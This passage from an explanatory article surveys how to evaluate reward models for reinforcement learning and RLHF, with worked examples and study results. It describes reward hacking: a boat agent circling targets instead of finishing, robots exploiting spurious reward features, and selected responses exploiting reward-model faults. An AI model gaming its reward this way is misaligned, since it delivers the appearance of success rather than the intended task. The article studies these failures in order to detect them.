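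HalfCheetah's random reward also had a TAC of −1, which is harder to explain by length. If it had drawn a new random number at every step, it would probably have ordered about half of the 50 pairs correctly and scored close to 0. Getting all 50 wrong suggests that it was a fixed random function of states and actions. Such a function tends to give the same policy more reward in nearly every pair, but which policy is a matter of chance, so another random function could easily have scored 1.

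A random function's PPAC score still depends partly on chance. The stages lie along a single path between two policies, so a fixed random function may rise or fall fairly steadily along it. This one scored −0.93, but one that happened to give the expert higher rewards might have scored 0.9 or more, well above the 0.75 for the true reward with a small bonus. Scoring a few dozen random functions would show how often this happens, and would take little extra computation because the same runs can be used for all of them.

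The path also limits which faults PPAC can detect. The bonus for an unrelated goal lowered the score only because the stages earned it to different degrees. If none of them had visited the bonus cell in DoorKey, the faulty function would have scored the same as the true reward. Wang and colleagues similarly describe a high PPAC as a necessary sign of a good reward model, and say it applies only to behaviour the recordings cover.

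## Whether a high score predicts a good trained policy

Suppose a candidate reward model for a boat race gives 10 points for finishing and 1 point for each floating target the boat hits. An evaluator collects recordings of three runs and asks a person to rank them. The targets reappear, so a boat can also circle through the same few until time runs out and never finish, but nobody has recorded a run of this kind.

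| Run | Person's rank | Targets hit | Finishes? | Candidate's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean race | 1 | 5 | Yes | 15 |
| Slow race | 2 | 2 | Yes | 12 |
| Breakdown | 3 | 1 | No | 1 |
| Circling (not collected) | 4 | 40 | No | 40 |

The candidate ranks all three pairs of collected runs the same way the person does, so its TAC is 1. The circling run would add three more pairs, all discordant, and the TAC would drop to (3 − 3)/6 = 0 even though the reward model had not changed.

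An agent trained on this candidate will probably end up circling. Training searches for behaviour with a high return, so it tends to find whatever the candidate overrates, even if it is rare. Suppose one in 10,000 runs by an untrained agent includes enough circling to outscore a clean race. A test set of 12 runs by that agent has about a 0.12% chance of containing one. An agent that practises for a million runs would come across about 100 of them even if it learned nothing, and when it does learn, each one makes circling more likely.

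Collecting more ordinary runs makes the fault harder to see. If the candidate orders n ordinary runs correctly but puts the circling run at the top instead of the bottom, its TAC is 1 − 4/(n + 1). The TAC is 0.69 with 12 ordinary runs and 0.96 with 99, but the trained agent circles in both cases.

The TAC also weights all pairs equally, so it doesn't reflect how serious an error is. If only one of ten judged pairs includes a circling run, a candidate that gets only that pair wrong has a TAC of 0.8, the same as a candidate that only swaps two nearly identical clean races.

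Measuring the error in the returns directly doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a test has 10,000 possible runs, and a candidate assigns the correct return to every run except circling, which it scores at 40 instead of 0. Its average error is 40/10,000 = 0.004 points, and its pairwise accuracy is at least 99.98%. But an agent that maximises this candidate's reward will circle, and if the best run has a true return of 15, the agent's regret is 15, the entire value of a clean race. As with EPIC, a small error guarantees a small regret only if the test covers the behaviour that the candidate's optimal policy would produce. Evaluators can rarely check this in advance, because they don't know what the optimal policy does until they compute it or train an agent.

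### Robots that fail after a near-perfect test

Learned reward models can have this problem even when the test looks sound. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) simulated a robot arm reaching for a target, a robot feeding a patient with a spoon, and a robot scratching an itch on a person's arm. They had an expert policy act with varying degrees of randomness, then used a known true reward to label pairs of the resulting trajectories. Each reward model learned from 52,326 pairs, the number of possible pairs among 324 trajectories. The test used 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories.

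The researchers then trained agents on the learned rewards and on the true reward:

| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success after training on it | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Without ties, those accuracies correspond to TACs of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.86. Bad training doesn't explain the failures, because in every task the learned reward model gave a higher return to the agent trained on it than to the successful agent trained on the true reward. In the feeding task, for example, the returns were 277 and 124.

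Tien and colleagues attribute the failures to causal confusion, in which a model rewards something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the data. Most of the feeding trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front. On that side, a coordinate for the spoon's position relative to the mouth falls as the spoon gets closer. The model rewarded a lower coordinate instead of a shorter distance, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching data, fast movement correlated slightly with reward, and the trained agent folded its arm and spun. In the test, the model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but the test contained nothing like the fast spinning.

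Holding out whole trajectories didn't reveal these faults because the held-out trajectories contained the same coincidences as the training data. The PPAC might have missed them too, because its stages range from a mediocre policy to the expert, and few policies in that range would reach behind the patient's head.

Even a distance from the known true reward can be misleading if the evaluator computes it on the wrong behaviour. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preference labels, for example by flipping 10% of them, the trained policies got much worse while test accuracy stayed high. The reward models trained on noisy labels were closer to the true reward in EPIC distance than those trained on clean labels when compared on the reward models' training data, but further away when compared on the behaviour of the trained agents.

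Missing information caused a similar failure in another feeding experiment. A robot trained with a reward model that couldn't observe the food brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model could observe the food. An agent that couldn't observe the food but trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time, so the agent's limited view wasn't the cause.

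Tien and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that exhibit the problem, so their results show that it can be severe but not how common it is. Their main experiments also used a fixed set of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues instead collected new comparisons as the agent learned, which should fill some of the gaps that a fixed set leaves.

### Reward models that can't train a second agent

When an agent and a reward model develop together, the agent's good behaviour may not show that the reward model is good. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this for rewards learned from preferences by freezing the finished reward model and training new agents on it from scratch. Gleave and colleagues had already found that new agents could fail when trained on rewards learned from demonstrations.

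In HalfCheetah, the simulated running task, every reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips. The researchers varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, with totals ranging from one million to eight million steps. For each setting, they repeated the reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each finished reward model. When the original agents trained longer, they performed better, but the new agents performed worse.

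McKinney and colleagues suggest that the longer training left too little variety in the comparisons. In the eight-million-step data they examined, most clips showed good running. A new agent starts with clumsy, random movements, and the reward model had little data on how to get from those to good running. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it from other effects of longer training.

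The researchers could see the cause more clearly in a gridworld with an inner and an outer room, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents spent most of their time there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room. A single neural network sometimes gave cells in the outer room higher rewards than any in the inner room. Some new agents did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged the outputs of five networks, these high rewards in the outer room shrank and every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so evaluating only them would not have revealed the difference.

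A larger error didn't always lead to worse agents. In a simpler gridworld, extra training moved the reward models further from the true reward in EPIC distance without noticeably harming the new agents. McKinney and colleagues warn that their tasks are simple and that remedies that worked on them may not work at a larger scale.

### Benchmarks for language models

For a language model, the prompt is the starting state and the response is the trajectory. A reward model takes both as input and outputs a number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an algorithm such as PPO or RLOO trains the language model to write responses with higher rewards. The reward model can also be used without training the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n responses and the one with the highest reward is selected.

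Benchmarks compare responses to the same prompt, so adding the same constant to all of a reward model's rewards for one prompt doesn't change its accuracy.

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first toolkit for testing these reward models. It covers chat, difficult chat questions, safety and reasoning, with 2,985 prompts and two responses to each. But its scores have become less useful for choosing between strong models. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that among the top reward models, higher *RewardBench* scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

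Frick and colleagues built a replacement called Preference Proxy Evaluations. It includes 16,038 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover 20 models. To find out which scores were useful, the researchers trained language models with selected reward models and put the resulting language models on Chatbot Arena for people to compare.

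The other part has 2,555 prompts with answers that a program can check, and 32 responses to each prompt from the same language model. These let an evaluator plot the quality of the selected response as n rises from 1 to 32. On one programming test, the curves for many reward models rose and then fell. The reason is similar to that in the boat race. If 1% of responses exploit a fault in the reward model, a set of 32 has a 27.5% chance of containing at least one of them. Such a rare fault would barely change pairwise accuracy.

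*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of *RewardBench*. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users, so they don't overlap with the tests used to grade trained models. In most sections, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on *RewardBench*, but the four-response format alone could account for much of the drop. If a model has an independent 90% chance of ranking the correct response above each of the three wrong ones, it picks the correct response only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time.

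*RewardBench 2* also handles ties sensibly. For a question such as "Name a color of the rainbow", the reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among correct ones. Unlike the TAC, this score allows small differences between equally good answers.

Malik and colleagues report that their scores correlate strongly with best-of-n results, but call the scores only a "helpful signal" for PPO. A reward model built from a different family of language models than the policy can produce a much worse policy, so the top model on the leaderboard may be the wrong choice. Malik and colleagues also list separate benchmarks for reward models that judge web agents. Web agents take a series of actions, so coverage is likely to be as much of a problem for these reward models as in the boat race.

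### How well accuracy predicts the result

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the relationship with ten reward models. They built all ten from the same language model but flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Every model then took a turn as the true reward while the other nine served as candidates, for 90 combinations in all. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each candidate delivered:

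(score after training on the candidate − score before) / (score after training on the true reward − score before)

For example, if the language model scores 2 before training, 6 after training on the true reward and 5 after training on the candidate, the result is 3/4. The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems a little harsh, but candidates with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies. With PPO, always choosing the most accurate candidate was about as good as always getting the second-best of nine policies.

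This experiment probably makes accuracy look better than it is in practice. Flipping labels at random mostly makes reward models noisier, whereas a reward for circling is a systematic fault. Wen and colleagues also analyse an ideal case in which the candidate equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both have normal distributions. Let d be the average gain in true reward for each extra point of candidate reward. They solve for its relationship with accuracy numerically, but there is also a simple formula:

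accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π

At 75% accuracy, each extra point of candidate reward brings half a point of true reward, and at 90% it brings about 0.9 points. In this ideal case, optimizing the candidate harder always raises the true reward on average. But in one of the best-of-n experiments, the true reward eventually fell for nearly all the candidates, so their errors can't have been only independent noise.

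For PPO, accuracy was most informative on test pairs that set a high-quality response against a middling one, while pairs of middling and poor responses worked better for best-of-n. This makes sense because PPO pushes the language model further towards high-reward responses than best-of-n does, and mistakes there do more damage. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67, but the advantage largely disappeared when the researchers held the number of human comparisons constant. Drawing the test responses from the language model they were going to train didn't consistently help.

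Later studies found weaker relationships:

| Study | Reward models | How the policy used them | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, with different shares of flipped labels | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | The same 10 | PPO | 0.61 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6, including one designed to train slowly | RLOO, one pass through the prompts | 0.20 or −0.54, depending on the test responses |
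| Shang and colleagues | 13, with a wide range of benchmark scores | RLOO | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| *R-Align* | Models with accuracies of 73% to 76% | RLHF | 0.37 |

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models of one to three billion parameters with each of the 13 reward models. They measured accuracy on the same prompts they used for training, so a mismatch in prompts can't explain the low correlations. Their reward models probably differed from one another in more ways than Wen and colleagues' ten did, which would leave more differences that accuracy doesn't measure. In both studies, accuracy was a poor way to distinguish reward models that were already close.

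The low figure from *R-Align* (2026) partly reflects how close its models were in accuracy. On a test of 1,000 pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 1.4 points, so chance could account for much of a three-point range. *R-Align* tests reward models that write out their reasoning, and it proposes a score based on both the reasons and the verdict. On the same benchmark, that score had a correlation of 0.95 with RLHF results.

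Other new scores also look promising. *Reward Auditor* (2025) measures the risk that a reward model will be unsuitable under altered conditions, and reports a rank correlation of −0.88 between that risk and the performance of trained policies under those conditions. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models that scored higher on its benchmark produced larger best-of-n gains in programming and mathematics. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims a significantly higher correlation than other benchmarks with both best-of-n and PPO results. In each case, the evidence comes from the paper that proposed the score, so it should be checked on someone else's reward models.

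The studies by Wen, Razin and Shang and their colleagues also used another reward model in place of human judgement in their main experiments. Their correlations show how well one reward model can replace another, which may differ from how well either matches human judgement. Frick and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to compare the trained models.

### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

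A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be slow to train on. RLOO raises the probability of a response if its reward is above the average for other responses to the same prompt. If the language model's likely responses all have nearly the same reward, each reward is close to that average, so the updates to the language model are small.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, the variance of the rewards given to responses that the language model is likely to write. Suppose three equally likely responses get rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 from one reward model, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 from another. Both models rank the responses in the same order, but the second gives 1,600 times the variance. The researchers prove a lower limit on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount.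 This limit is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so with everything else equal, it is about 12 times higher for the first model.

Multiplying all the rewards by 40 would give the first model the same variance, so the comparison is fair only if both models are on the same scale. Razin and colleagues normalized their reward models for this reason. The important quantity is how much of its range a reward model uses on likely responses. The TAC and pairwise accuracy can't measure this because they don't depend on the size of the gaps.

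To test the theory, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models. They built one by taking the true reward and shrinking the gaps between responses without changing their order. The table compares it with two learned models and the true reward:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own responses | Accuracy on responses from a standard data set |
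|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the language model's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from the standard data set | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking with small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model with the perfect ranking raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under learned models and sometimes fell.

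Across six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the early gain in true reward, and an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy alone had a negative correlation, but Razin and colleagues attribute this to including the perfectly accurate but slow model and say it doesn't hold in general. The result shows that accuracy isn't enough, but it doesn't show that less accurate reward models are better. Best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks outputs, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there.

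Variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model. When the researchers trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one language model to another. The reward model with the lowest *RewardBench* score of the four had the highest variance, and the reward it assigned rose the most during training. But it was inaccurate, so the gain didn't carry over to the true reward.

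### Errors that help an agent learn

Some errors can speed up training. Shang and colleagues analyse a simplified learner that chooses among a fixed set of responses. Each response has a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. At every moment, the logit grows at a rate of

probability of the response × (its reward − the current average reward)

Suppose an excellent response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is 0.01 + 0.16 − 0.79 = −0.62. The excellent response's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, while the mediocre one's grows at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, more than 17 times as fast, so the learner settles on the mediocre response and can stay there for a very long time.

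Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average reward drops to −0.98, the excellent response's logit grows at a rate of about 0.020, and the mediocre one's shrinks slightly. The learner moves toward the excellent response without first moving toward the mediocre one. An accuracy test would penalize this reward model for failing to rank the mediocre response above the bad ones.

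Shang and colleagues use this analysis to adjust the accuracy score. They ignore a wrong ranking if every rejected response has a reward below the average for the language model's own responses, because training won't make those responses more common. For example, if the average is 0.4 and a good response gets 0.1, a bad response that gets 0.2 doesn't count as an error, but one that gets 0.6 does. The adjusted score usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with them was still below 0.4.

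The same problem can arise with partial credit. In another experiment, a language model had to follow two instructions at once. One reward function gave 0.5 for each instruction it followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. If one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit sometimes led the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. Partial credit orders the responses as most people would, so it would do at least as well as the all-or-nothing reward on a preference test. In other cases, however, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit and failed with the all-or-nothing reward.

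### Checking the candidate before full training

For a language model, best-of-n is a quick first check. The evaluator uses the candidate reward model to pick the best of 1, 4, 16 and 32 responses, then asks people to compare the winners. If the winners get worse as n grows, the candidate has a fault that training would probably exploit. Frick and colleagues say that choosing from 32 responses moves a language model about as far from its starting behaviour as PPO does. A candidate can still pass this check and fail in training, since Wen and colleagues found PPO results harder to predict than best-of-n results.

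For a robot or a boat, the evaluator can train an agent briefly in a simulator and save copies along the way. Suppose three successive copies have returns of 5, 20 and 40 under the candidate reward, but the person likes each one less than the one before. The evaluator has then found a fault in the candidate reward without knowing the true reward or finishing the training.

The evaluator should add recordings of these copies to the test set, along with new comparisons between them and the best runs already collected, and report the score on the new pairs separately. In the boat race with 12 ordinary runs, adding a circling run lowers the overall TAC only to 0.69, but the TAC on the 12 new pairs is −1. Staging trajectories that break likely coincidences also helps, such as one in which the spoon ends up behind the patient's head.

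If the reward model is trained on the new comparisons, the evaluator should keep the older recordings of poor and middling behaviour in the training data. McKinney and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model trained on too few such recordings may fail to train a new agent. The evaluator will also need fresh comparisons to test the revised model.

The most direct check is to freeze the candidate reward model and train a few policies on it from scratch, each with a different random seed. If a fault ruins 30% of training runs, there is a 70% chance that it won't appear in a single run, but only a 17% chance that it won't appear in any of five. For a language model, these runs should start from the same model the engineers plan to train, since the best reward model can vary with the starting point.

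When a trained policy behaves badly, the evaluator can tell whether the reward or the training is at fault by comparing the policy's return with the expert's, as in the shortfall test.

Training five policies for each of 20 candidates would take 100 runs. An evaluator can reduce this to 15 by first using the TAC or pairwise accuracy to remove the clearly bad candidates, then training policies only for the best three. The evidence supports using the scores this way, but not choosing among the last three by score alone.
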